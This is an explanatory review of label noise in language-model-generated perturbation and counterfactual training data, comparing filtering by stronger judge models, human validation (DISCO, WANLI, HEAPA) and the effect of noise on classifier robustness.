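# Label noise in model-generated perturbation data: filtering by stronger models, human validation and robustness

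## What perturbation data is and how its labels go wrong

Perturbation data are training examples that a language model makes by editing existing ones. They are used mostly in text classification, where a model assigns each text one of a few labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Some edits are meant to change the correct label and others to preserve it. Each new example gets the label it should have if the edit worked, but some edits fail, so some labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels is the label noise. Research groups have reached four different conclusions about how to handle it: filter the data with a stronger model, have people check it, keep nearly all of it, or correct and reweight the labels. They disagree mainly about whether cleaner labels make the resulting model more robust, meaning that it stays accurate on texts that differ from its training data.

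### Why models train on edited examples

A classifier learns whatever features predict the label in its training set, including spurious ones, which don't predict the label in general. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) showed this with film reviews. In the original reviews, "romantic" tended to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and simple classifiers gave both words heavy weight.

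To fix this, they paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of each review while changing as little else as possible. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film three stars out of ten. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. Workers can make a review positive without changing the word "horror", so after the editing it appears about equally often under both labels and no longer helps predict the label. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80% of new originals right and 51% of revised ones, which is about chance. It got 84% and 87% after training on originals and revisions together.

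Much of the evidence on perturbation data comes from another task, natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defined the three possible labels for their annotators. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that the premise does not determine whether it is true or false.

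The hypothesis "The man wears glasses" follows from the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise." "The man has no glasses" contradicts the premise, and "The man wears bifocals" is neutral, since the glasses could be of any sort. These sentences also come from Kaushik and colleagues, whose workers edited pairs from SNLI, a standard English collection for the task. The edits stop classifiers from relying on habits of phrasing in the original hypotheses that give the label away. Because of those habits, a classifier that never saw the premises got 69% of the SNLI labels right, while always guessing the most common label would give 35%. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained on 500,000 SNLI pairs and got 90.4% of the original pairs right, but only 54.3% of the pairs whose premises the workers had rewritten.

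People wrote all of these edits, spending about five minutes on each review, and were paid $10,778 for about 11,500 finished examples. Language models now do much of this work because they write edits far more cheaply, but often no person reads the result.

### Two kinds of edit, and how they fail

A counterfactual is a small edit that should change the correct label, like the reversed review. (Researchers who study explanations also use the word for an edit that changes a model's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes; Wang and colleagues distinguish the two senses.) A label-preserving perturbation, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or a stretch of irrelevant text, should leave the correct label unchanged. A model can learn which features matter from counterfactuals and which to ignore from label-preserving perturbations.

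Irrelevant context can distract even large models. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to pad multiple-choice questions with coherent but irrelevant context. An automatic check removed any version that changed the question's meaning or was too long. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost about 45% of their performance on average. The researchers had searched for distractions that would make the models fail, so ordinary digressions probably do less harm. Fine-tuning on such examples helped much more than rewording the prompt.

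The meaning check was needed because a small edit can change the correct label. Suppose the premise is that a girl has a tennis ball in her left pocket, and the hypothesis is that she has one in her pocket. The premise entails the hypothesis. Shortening the premise to "has a tennis ball" makes the pair neutral, because the ball could now be in her hand. One of Kaushik's workers made roughly this edit on purpose, as a counterfactual, and labelled it correctly. If a generator produced the same sentence as a paraphrase, the pair would wrongly keep its entailment label.

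Counterfactuals fail in more ways. The simplest failure is an edit that is meant to flip the label but doesn't change the text enough to do so. If the worker with the sports film review had changed "worst" to "wildest" but left the three-star rating unchanged, most readers would still have taken the review as negative, yet it would have been labeled positive in the data.

With three labels, an edit can also change the label to the wrong one. A model asked for a sentence that contradicts "Students are inside of a lecture hall" may write "The students are bored", which is neither entailed nor contradictory. GPT-3 tended to make this mistake when Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) used it to write counterfactuals in *DISCO*. Annotators found that, of the filtered edits meant to turn entailment into contradiction, nearly 98% were no longer entailment but only 79% were contradictions. The label flip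 rate is the share of counterfactuals whose correct label changed, and the formula of Wang and colleagues counts a change to the wrong label as a success. *DISCO* uses the name only for edits that reach the target label and calls the looser count the "soft" flip rate. The strict count is more useful for judging training data, since an edit that reaches the wrong label enters the data as an error.

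Competent readers also disagree about the labels of some edits. Wang and colleagues give the example of a news report about the pitcher Randy Johnson, who struck out 14 batters as the Arizona Diamondbacks ended a losing streak. Told to change the topic from sport to business, Llama3-70B wrote that Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and moved the losing streak to the stock market, but it kept Johnson, the Diamondbacks and the New York Mets. A reader who knows baseball may still label this sport, while one who does not may label it business because of the market terms. The written reasoning of a model acting as judge went back and forth before settling on business. Across the study, the 90 annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

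Even a correctly labelled edit may not be useful. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model to show that an ideal edit changes the features that determine the label and nothing else. If there are several such features and editors change only one, the rest appear under both labels, as "horror" does, and a model trained on the edits learns to ignore them. For example, if editors reversed reviews by rewriting only the overall verdict and the star rating, the model would learn to ignore praise for the acting. Checking the labels would not catch this problem, because they are all correct.

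### From seed example to trained model

The pipelines differ in detail, but most go through the same steps.

1. Choose the seed examples. Kaushik and colleagues drew reviews at random, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones; Chen and colleagues preferred pairs that a model found ambiguous.
2. Generate. The generator, the model that writes the perturbations, receives a seed and an instruction. In one method that Wang and colleagues tested, it first picks out the key words in the text and then rewrites around them.
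3. Assign the intended label: the target label for a counterfactual, the seed's own label for a label-preserving perturbation. Nobody has yet checked that the text fits, so this is where most label noise comes in.
4. Filter or check. A judge, meaning a model that labels, accepts or rejects what the generator wrote, may do this. So may people, who read either everything or a sample (human validation). The share of examples that a filter keeps is its retention rate.
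5. Fine-tune the student, usually a smaller model, on what remains, often together with the original data.
6. Test the student, on ordinary test data and on sets that someone has built to expose shortcuts.

Proposals to filter usually use a "stronger" model as judge, meaning one that is more accurate on the task than the student or the generator. The stronger model need not be larger. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a 110-million-parameter BERT model fine-tuned on news topics was more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B, which is over 600 times its size and was only prompted. BERT reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 95, compared with 78 for Qwen.

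### Kinds of noise

Two data sets with 10% wrong labels can affect a student model very differently, depending on the kind of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, makes the usual distinction between random and systematic error. Random errors are unrelated to an example's content and come from slips, inconsistent judgement or randomness in a model's output. Systematic errors recur on particular kinds of example, as when a model keeps misreading one topic or style of writing. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) makes a finer distinction, between error rates that depend on the true class and rates that depend on the text itself. GPT-3's weakness at contradictions resembles class-dependent noise, because the errors are concentrated under one label.

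A data set can have a low overall noise rate and still have mostly wrong labels on one kind of sentence. Suppose 15% of the sentences in a data set contain a negation, and the generator mislabels two thirds of them and labels the rest of the data correctly. The overall noise rate is only 10%, but a student model trained on these data will learn the wrong rule for negation, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident in that rule. Diochnos points out that labels from an earlier model can be wrong more than half the time on some parts of the data.

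Students do seem to inherit such errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. It reports that 79% of the names a student missed were at places where the model that labelled its training data also erred. The figure was 55% for names that the student found but put in the wrong category. Some of the overlap must come from names that are hard for any model, so 79% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of misses that the student inherited. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) found that classifiers trained on model-written labels were less accurate than those trained on trusted labels, varied more between training runs, and plateaued earlier. Lu and Smith attribute much of the risk to non-random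 errors.

This is also a reason for caution about experiments that flip labels at random. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that real annotation errors in named entity recognition were considerably harder to cope with than simulated ones.

The Randy Johnson story is ambiguous, so there may be no correct label to restore. Whether it counts as noise depends on whose reading the data set adopts. A filter that requires agreement will drop such cases, and a majority vote will give them a more definite label than the text supports.

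Finally, input noise is corruption of the text, such as typing errors, broken grammar or missing words, that leaves the label correct. It tends to do less damage than wrong labels. The same review describes a comparison by Li and Sen, across three model families and three tasks, in which grammatical and typing errors hurt fine-tuned models less than wrong labels did.

### What a wrong label costs

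For random errors with two labels there is a classical rule. Let r be the share of labels that chance has flipped, and let e be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with a recorded label in two situations: the label is right and the classifier wrong, or the label is wrong and the classifier right. Together these have probability

(1 − r)e + r(1 − e) = r + (1 − 2r)e.

So noise at rate r raises every classifier's apparent error and multiplies the differences between classifiers by 1 − 2r, but it does not change their order. At 20% noise, true errors of 5% and 15% appear as 23% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six.

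Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap that has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2r takes 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples. This means n noisy examples carry roughly as much information as n(1 − 2r)² clean ones. At 10% noise, 10,000 examples carry about as much information as 6,400 clean ones. At 20% the equivalent is about 3,600, and at 50% it is zero.

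Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a guarantee of this form in 1988. In the version that Diochnos gives, a learner chooses among H candidate classifiers and takes the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. It will end up with a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has

2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

examples, where r may be any upper bound on the noise rate that is itself below one half.

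Under this rule, filtering hurts the student if it discards too many good examples. Suppose 10% of 10,000 examples are mislabeled and a filter removes all 1,000 errors. The filter could also discard 2,600 good examples before the student would have been better off with the unfiltered data.

These calculations assume that every example has the same noise rate and that the examples are independent. The Angluin and Laird guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) derives the same factor for a training loss that corrects for the noise, but most student models do not use such a loss. Perturbation data violate nearly all of these assumptions. Natural language inference has three labels rather than two, several edits may share one seed, and the chance of an error depends on what the generator had to write.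 The rule is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of the effect of the mildest kind of label noise.

It does not carry over to input noise. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data in which up to half of the samples had half their tokens replaced. The damaged samples still contained usable words. Their fitted curves imply that a set with half its samples corrupted was about as useful as a clean set half its size for next-word prediction, and as a clean set about 60% its size for translation.

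### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

The classical rule is about in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on clean examples of the same sort as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data, such as product reviews for a model trained on film reviews. Robustness is a looser word for how well accuracy holds up under such a shift, or when someone perturbs the inputs. There are many ways to test it, so a claim about robustness means little until the reader knows which test was used.

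The two accuracies can move in opposite directions. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on two sets of 3,400 reviews, one with only originals and one with equal numbers of originals and revisions.

| Test data | Originals only | Originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (in-distribution) | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

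Anyone who had tested only on film reviews would have concluded that the edits did slight harm.

Filtering can also affect in-distribution accuracy and robustness differently, and either could benefit more. Some label errors agree with a spurious feature, as when a failed edit leaves a horror film's review positive but the data record it as negative. Such an error does little harm on test data where horror and complaint still go together, but more on data where they do not, so removing it should mainly help out of distribution. On the other hand, a judge model is most confident about examples that resemble familiar ones. If it rejects every example on which its confidence is low, it will remove correct but unusual edits along with the wrong ones, and the unusual edits may be the ones that prepare a student model for unfamiliar text. In-distribution accuracy could then rise because the labels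 are cleaner, while robustness falls.

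## The case for filtering with a stronger model

Filtering is attractive partly because generated text is cheap. The hand-written edits of Kaushik and colleagues cost nearly a dollar each, while *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write 10,000 pairs of instructions and responses for less than $20. The tasks differ, but at prices like these a team can generate far more edits than it needs and discard most of them. It then needs only a judge that can tell good edits from bad ones, and judging edits is often easier than writing good ones.

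A model can generate correct answers without ranking them highest. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix, a task where a computer can check every answer. The model's first answer was right 20% of the time. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was right 60% of the time, but the one it ranked highest was right only 19% of the time. An outside checker could therefore have tripled the model's accuracy by picking the correct answer from those 50.

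Filtering can also remove systematic errors, which more data of the same kind would only reinforce.

### DISCO

*DISCO* (2022) describes itself as the first system to produce counterfactual training data with a large language model. It works on natural language inference and edits only the premise. A parser splits the premise into phrases, and the system blanks out each one in turn and prompts GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the hypothesis becomes true, false or merely possible. It tries every phrase because nobody can tell in advance which one controls the label, so it generates many more edits than it will keep.

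Simple rules then discard obvious failures, such as text that copies the prompt or repeats the hypothesis. They also discard edits that flip the label with a common negation word, because a student model could learn the word as a shortcut.

The remaining edits go to a judge, which Chen and colleagues call the teacher. It is DeBERTa-v2, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on four inference data sets. It is far smaller than GPT-3, but it was among the most accurate models on this task at the time. The teacher scores each edit by the shift in probability towards the new label:

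p(new label | edited pair) − p(new label | original pair).

Suppose the teacher gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.05 for the original pair and 0.90 for the edited pair. The shift is 0.85, so the filter keeps the edit. If the edit raises the probability only to 0.15, the shift is 0.10 and the filter discards the edit. Subtracting the original probability also limits the possible shift for ambiguous pairs, which *DISCO* favors as seeds. If the original pair already had a probability of 0.40 for the new label, even a perfect edit cannot score above 0.60.

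To see how well this worked, Chen and colleagues had crowd workers label 510 of the surviving edits. Three workers labelled each edit without seeing the original, and the majority label was used. By this measure, 83.1% of the edits had the target label and 93.3% no longer had the original one. If the same rates hold for all 75,000 examples in the final data set, about 12,600 have a wrong label. In about 5,000 of these the edit failed to change the label, and in the other 7,600 it changed the label to the wrong one. Allowing only for sampling error, the total could be between about 10,000 and 15,000. Some of these are probably disagreements rather than mistakes, since the hand-written edits of Kaushik and colleagues scored 82.6% on the same check.

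The student, RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters), still did well when trained on these data. The baseline was the same model trained on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the *DISCO* data raised its average from 71.0 to 77.5 on seven robustness tests, most of them built to expose shortcuts, and from 76.7 to 79.4 on three out-of-distribution sets. Chen and colleagues report the best of five training runs in each case. A plain mean of their seven robustness scores gives a somewhat smaller gain, from 74.8 to 79.9.

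Chen and colleagues did not train a student on all the edits, including those the teacher rejected. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from GPT-3's edits. They conclude that the filtering step is essential, but they infer this from a comparison with WANLI, a data set that people labelled and that differs from *DISCO* in how GPT-3 generated it. In another comparison, adding 92,000 examples from Tailor, an earlier generator, lowered the student's score on all ten tests. But Tailor makes different edits with a different model, so this does not isolate the filter's effect either. They explain that the cost of large-scale prompting kept them from testing every part of the pipeline. However, the unfiltered edits already existed, so training a student on them would have required only some fine-tuning.

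*Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to *DISCO*, leaves the same gap. It uses the same shift score and keeps edits that score above 0.7, but the judge is the student itself, trained on the original data, rather than a stronger model. It also pairs high-scoring edits with rejected, low-scoring ones to train the generator to prefer the high-scoring ones. This raised the yield of usable edits to about 16,000 from 20,000 seeds, compared with 12,000 for a rerun of *DISCO* with a generator of the same size.

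With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the student's F1 score on ambiguous SNLI pairs was 58.3 without any edits, 61.3 with *DISCO* edits and 64.9 with the new method, or 63.1 without that method's preference training. So a judge no stronger than the student can apparently be useful, and rejected edits can be worth keeping for another purpose. But every comparison that used a large language model included a filter, so these results don't measure the value of filtering itself either.

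Some tasks need a judge that checks more than one label. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model classifies the opinion about one feature of a product. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", a valid edit might reverse the opinion of the battery and leave the screen alone. Changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" fails because the new sentence both criticises and praises the trackpad. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) therefore checks that the target opinion has flipped, that the other opinions have not, and that the sentence is fluent and free of contradictions. The system also repairs clumsy sentences before checking them, so any gain in a student model would not come from the filter alone.

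### A worked filter

Suppose a judge used as a filter rejects 75% of the wrong examples and 10% of the right ones. Starting from 10,000 examples with 20% noise, it keeps 500 of the 2,000 wrong examples and 7,200 of the 8,000 right ones. This lowers the noise to 6.5% but also discards 800 right examples.

The effective-sample rule for random errors converts this into an equivalent number of clean examples by subtracting the number of wrong examples from the number of right ones, squaring the result, and dividing by the total. This gives 3,600 before filtering and (7,200 − 500)² / 7,700, or about 5,830, after filtering.

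| Noise before | Examples kept | Noise after | Clean equivalent before | Clean equivalent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,700 | 6.5% | 3,600 | 5,830 |
| 10% | 8,350 | 3.0% | 6,400 | 7,380 |
| 5% | 8,675 | 1.4% | 8,100 | 8,180 |
| 2% | 8,870 | 0.6% | 9,216 | 8,670 |

The filter helps a great deal at 20% noise, barely helps at 5%, and does harm at 2%. The break-even point is about 4.6% noise. Catching more errors would not lower it much, since even a judge that caught every error would break even at about 3.4% if it still rejected 10% of the good examples. When noise is low, the good examples a judge rejects matter more than the errors it misses.

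Filtering can still be the better choice in the bottom row if extra edits are cheap to generate. The team can generate about 11,300 edits and filter them down to 10,000 with 0.6% noise. These are worth about 9,780 clean examples, more than 10,000 unfiltered edits are worth. This applies when the size of the training set is the limit. If the number of edits is the limit, the team should skip filtering, because all 11,300 unfiltered edits would be worth about 10,400 clean examples. Generating extra edits also helps less when the team runs out of new seed sentences, since a student model learns less from ten edits of one sentence than from ten edits of different sentences.

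A rejection rate of 75% for wrong examples is plausible. In *DKL* (2026), a Llama 3.1 70B judge removed about 71% of the question-answer pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. It kept only pairs that it scored ten out of ten, which shrank two sets of questions by 26% and 32%. Unless more than a third of the questions were ill-formed, it must also have removed good ones.

The noise rate may also vary between kinds of edit within one data set, so a filter may help some kinds much more than others. In Chen and colleagues' check of *DISCO* edits, 92% of those meant to turn contradiction into entailment reached the target label, compared with 76% of those meant to turn contradiction into neutral.

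By this arithmetic, *DISCO* would have benefited from a second filter, provided the second judge could catch errors the first had missed. About 17% of its labels were still wrong after the first filter, which is far above the break-even point.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Feng and colleagues prove a result about how good a judge has to be. They assume two labels, a simple linear student and unlimited generated data. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the share of right examples that the judge keeps, and ψ the share of wrong examples that it keeps. The student then becomes as accurate as the best possible classifier if

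p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and if p is above this breakdown point, it learns the exact opposite of the true labels.

The judge keeps φ(1 − p) right examples for every ψp wrong ones. With unlimited data the student in effect takes a majority vote among them, so it learns the right labels exactly when the inequality holds. The breakdown point is 50% with no filter, where φ and ψ are both 1, and 100% with a perfect judge. For the judge in the worked example, with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.25, it is about 78%. The student could therefore still learn the right labels from a data set in which three out of four are wrong, even though this judge misses a quarter of all errors.

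When noise is below 50%, this argument supports filtering only as a way to reduce the amount of data the student needs, as in the table. Under the theorem, the student reaches the best possible accuracy at those noise levels even without a filter, so filtering doesn't change what it finally learns.

The theorem is more useful for systematic noise. In the earlier data set, 10% of all labels were wrong, but two thirds of the labels on negated sentences were. If the breakdown point applies to negated sentences separately, a student trained on the unfiltered data learns the wrong rule for them, because 67% is above the breakdown point of 50%. The filter in the worked example raises the breakdown point to 78%, so a student trained on the filtered data learns the right rule. But the judge has to catch 75% of the errors on negated sentences in particular, and a judge that has the same trouble with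 negation as the generator will not.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on the eigenvalue task. They had the first model label 10 million matrices, 50 times as many as it was trained on, and trained a new model on the results. Without a filter, the new model was less accurate than the first. With a perfect check, its accuracy nearly doubled. They then weakened the check by letting some wrong answers through at random. The new model became more accurate than the first once the breakdown point reached about 65%, which corresponds to a check that accepts every right answer and slightly more than half of the wrong ones. A fairly weak filter can therefore be enough, although random errors are the easiest kind for a student model to cope with.

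The second experiment shows that general ability is not enough reason to choose a model as a judge. Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and either Llama-3 or Llama-2 itself selected which ones to train on. Llama-3 was the better summariser, but its selection was about as good as picking at random, while Llama-2's own selection produced a student better than the generator. The reason a stronger model can fail as a judge depends on its relation to the generator. It is therefore safer to have people label a small sample of the edits and measure φ and ψ on it before training.

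Generating more data cannot make up for every weakness in a judge. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with a judge that was wrong about 8% of the time, students trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than students trained on more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) offers a likely explanation, based on an analysis of a linear model. The part of the student's error caused by randomness in the generated data shrinks as more data are added, but the part caused by the judge remains. If the judge consistently favours one sort of example, the student learns the same bias. More data therefore helps only until the judge's bias becomes the main source of error.

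### Recent tests

*C-ing Clearly* (Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the control that *DISCO* lacks, though it uses a different kind of generated data. Models wrote reports on security flaws in assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. They were given the known flaws and had to explain them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model named the right flaws in 97–99% of its reports, but Qwen2.5-14B did so in only 58–59%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on either all of its own reports or only those that matched the known answer.

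The benefit depended heavily on the prompt. When the generator saw only the assembly code, filtering raised the student's F1 score from 21.4 to 21.8. When it also saw the more readable original C program, filtering raised the score from 18.5 to 24.0. The two sets of reports had almost the same error rate, so the error rate alone cannot explain the difference. Nearly all of the larger gain was in recall, the share of real flaws that the student found, which rose from 14.6% to 22.6%. This would make sense if reports that left out flaws had taught the student to do the same.

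Filtering also changed which prompt performed best, so a team that compared prompts on unfiltered output would have picked the wrong one. But this filter checked each report against a known answer, while a judge of perturbation data has to work out the answer. The result is closer to a best case than to what a typical judge would achieve.

The gain disappears for open-ended responses. Mehri and colleagues had GPT-4o mini revise its own first drafts and then judge whether each revision was better. It approved about half of the 10,000 pairs. A student trained on 4,000 of the approved pairs won 42.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. A student trained on all 10,000 won 44.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Random subsets did worse than judged ones, so the judge did select more useful examples, but no filtered set beat the full one.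 The filter saved training time without improving the student. The judge was the same model as the generator, and it rated quality rather than checking a label, so this tests the case for a stronger model only indirectly.

The most detailed figures on a judge's output come from mathematics. *HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model being trained on maths problems also writes new ones by changing only the numbers in existing problems, which usually changes the answer. GPT-5-nano then decides whether each new problem is well posed and, if so, works out the answer, so this judge supplies labels as well as rejecting examples. Of 281,000 candidates, 68.9% passed. Most of the rest were ambiguous or impossible to solve. The team checked 400 accepted problems by hand and found wrong answers in 1.2%, or about five problems, so the true rate could be anything from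 about 0.4% to 3%.

To measure how much such errors matter, the team deliberately corrupted some of the accepted answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting data. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, for two collections of seed problems.

| Added noise | DAPO-Math | OpenR1-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 44.0 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| 3% | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| 5% | 48.2 | 41.6 |
| Same training without HeaPA | 46.5 | 39.9 |

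Adding 5% noise erased about 60% of the system's gain, though Wang and colleagues call this decline gradual. Under the effective-sample rule, 5% noise is equivalent to losing 19% of the new data, which seems too little to explain such a drop. Scores vary by about half a point between training runs, so the one-point drop at 1% noise may be partly chance, but the scores in both columns fall with each increase in noise. If the pattern holds elsewhere, filtering is worthwhile at lower noise rates than the worked example suggests, at least in this kind of training, where a model learns by trial and error from whether its final answers match the recorded ones.

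The same team also tried doing without the judge by having the model rewrite problems it had already solved at least once, keeping the answer the same. In a basic version of the training, these edits beat the judged ones by 1.4 points on both collections. In the full system, the two nearly tied on DAPO-Math, at 51.0 and 51.1, and the judged edits led by 1.1 points on OpenR1-Math. A stronger judge is therefore most useful when the edit has to change the answer. If an edit that keeps the answer would serve the same training purpose, the original label may work nearly as well.

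## The case for human validation

*DISCO* and *HEAPA* both used human checks on a sample of the output to find out how well their filters worked. Such checks matter because some labels depend on how people read the text. A film review, for example, is positive only if competent readers would take it as positive. A model can often predict their judgment accurately, but only the readers' own answers can show whether the prediction was right.

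### What readers found

The older figures come from research on adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for small edits that make a classifier fail but are supposed to preserve the label. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, ran such attacks on five standard language tasks and rejected more than 85% of what most of the methods produced. Most of these rejections came from automatic rules that did not check labels. The rules first removed edits that did not fool all three target models, and edits that changed more than 15% of the words. For the five methods that alter individual words, they removed 77–85% of the edits, depending on the task.

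Five people then read each surviving edit, and 54–71% of these edits were rejected. In about a third to a half of the surviving edits, fewer than four of the five readers agreed on a label. In another 18–31%, at least four agreed on a label that differed from the original. Of these figures, the 18–31% is the closest to a label error rate.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) asked 378 people to judge short reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the attacked texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The 28% error rate for attacked texts overstates the label noise, because readers also disagreed with the original label on 11% of unaltered texts. If readers were equally reliable on both, about 22% of the attacked texts had changed sentiment. Some of that 22% is probably reader confusion, because readers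 also found the attacked texts less clear.

Readers gave the original label to 87.5% of the texts from the best attack, but to only 55.4% for the two worst, BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. Both of these use a BERT-style language model to propose words that fit the gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues note of a similar attack that such a model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. "Good" and "bad", for example, fit the same gaps. The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the label, so limiting edits more strictly would not have solved the problem.

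The most recent of these checks found far fewer errors. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini add irrelevant context to questions, and five students compared 800 altered questions with the originals, 200 from each of four datasets. The students judged that the answer was unchanged in 99.0% of the questions from TruthfulQA, 98.5% from MMLU, 94.0% from OpenbookQA and 91.0% from CommonsenseQA.

### Why the rates differ

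Better generators may explain part of the improvement, but the studies also measured different things. Swapping a word can remove the one word that carries the sentiment, while adding a sentence leaves the original question intact. An automatic meaning check had removed some bad edits before the students saw any. The students also saw both versions and only had to say whether the answer was still the same, whereas Dyrmishi's readers labelled each text without seeing its original.

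The method of judging can affect results as much as the attack does. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), raters found that 82% of BAE's successful edits preserved the sentiment, compared with 55.4% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Mozes and colleagues averaged three or four people's ratings for each text, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted single answers and used texts of at most 50 words, where each word matters more. The attacks also targeted different models, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

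Attacks also select for bad labels. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 edits that should preserve the label, but 50 accidentally change it. A fairly accurate classifier will correctly change its answer on, say, 45 of those 50, and wrongly change it on perhaps 95 of the other 950. An attack keeps the 140 edits that changed the answer. Of these, 45 (32%) have a wrong label, compared with 5% of all the edits. Label error rates for attacks are therefore a poor guide to those for ordinary training data, where edits aren't selected for making a model fail.

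Edits written by people can also have wrong labels. Mozes and colleagues also asked 43 crowd workers to fool a sentiment classifier by swapping words without changing the meaning. Independent raters found that only 58% of the successful edits had kept the sentiment, a lower share than for any of the four algorithms tested. The workers could see the classifier's response after every change, and the easiest way to change its prediction is to change the review's actual sentiment. This supports having edits checked by people who did not write them.

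### WANLI

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built *WANLI*, a large training set for natural language inference, by having GPT-3 write the examples and people judge them. The examples are looser than most perturbations because GPT-3 wrote new sentences that imitated the reasoning of existing examples. One existing example, from the MultiNLI collection, pairs a 5 percent probability that a part is free of defects with a 95 percent chance that it has one. From this and similar pairs, GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

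The process had four stages:

1. The team picked seeds that a trained model found ambiguous and grouped each with four similar examples that had the same label.
2. GPT-3 wrote up to five new pairs for each group, 372,404 in all.
3. Simple rules removed defective pairs, such as the 79,278 in which premise and hypothesis were identical. The team then kept the more ambiguous half of the rest.
4. Two crowd workers read each of 118,724 pairs, without seeing an intended label. Each could label the pair, revise it first, or discard it.

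The team dropped a pair if either worker discarded it. If both workers labelled the pair but disagreed, the team chose one of their labels at random. It kept 107,885 pairs, or 91%, and 3.5% of these contain a revision. That share is low partly because the team accepted a revision only when both workers had made one. In pilots, workers with more freedom had reintroduced the phrasing habits that reveal the label in hand-written data.

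The labels were the workers' main contribution. Before the review, the team balanced the pairs so that a third came from prompts for contradictions, but workers labeled only 15% as contradictions. If workers discarded all three kinds of pair about equally often, more than half of the pairs meant to be contradictions were not. Without the workers' labels, these errors alone would have left about 18% of the data set mislabeled.

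Reviewing examples cost much less than writing them by hand. Workers earned 12 cents per reading, so two readings of every pair cost about $28,500, or 26 cents per finished example. The handwritten edits of Kaushik and colleagues cost nearly a dollar each. But generating the text with GPT-3 cost only $678, so human review made up almost the entire cost.

RoBERTa-large trained only on *WANLI* beat the same model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset almost four times as large, on all eight out-of-distribution tests. The table shows three of them. HANS tests whether models rely on words shared between premise and hypothesis, Adversarial NLI contains examples that people wrote to fool existing models, and NLI Diagnostics covers a range of linguistic phenomena.

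| Test data | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and WANLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.3% | 89.9% | 80.2% |
| HANS | 78.1% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the data without human review, so the review's share of this gain is unknown. They explain that testing each part of the pipeline would have cost too much. But as with *DISCO*, this comparison would have added almost no cost, because every pair already had an intended label from its prompt and training a model on *WANLI* took about three hours on one GPU.

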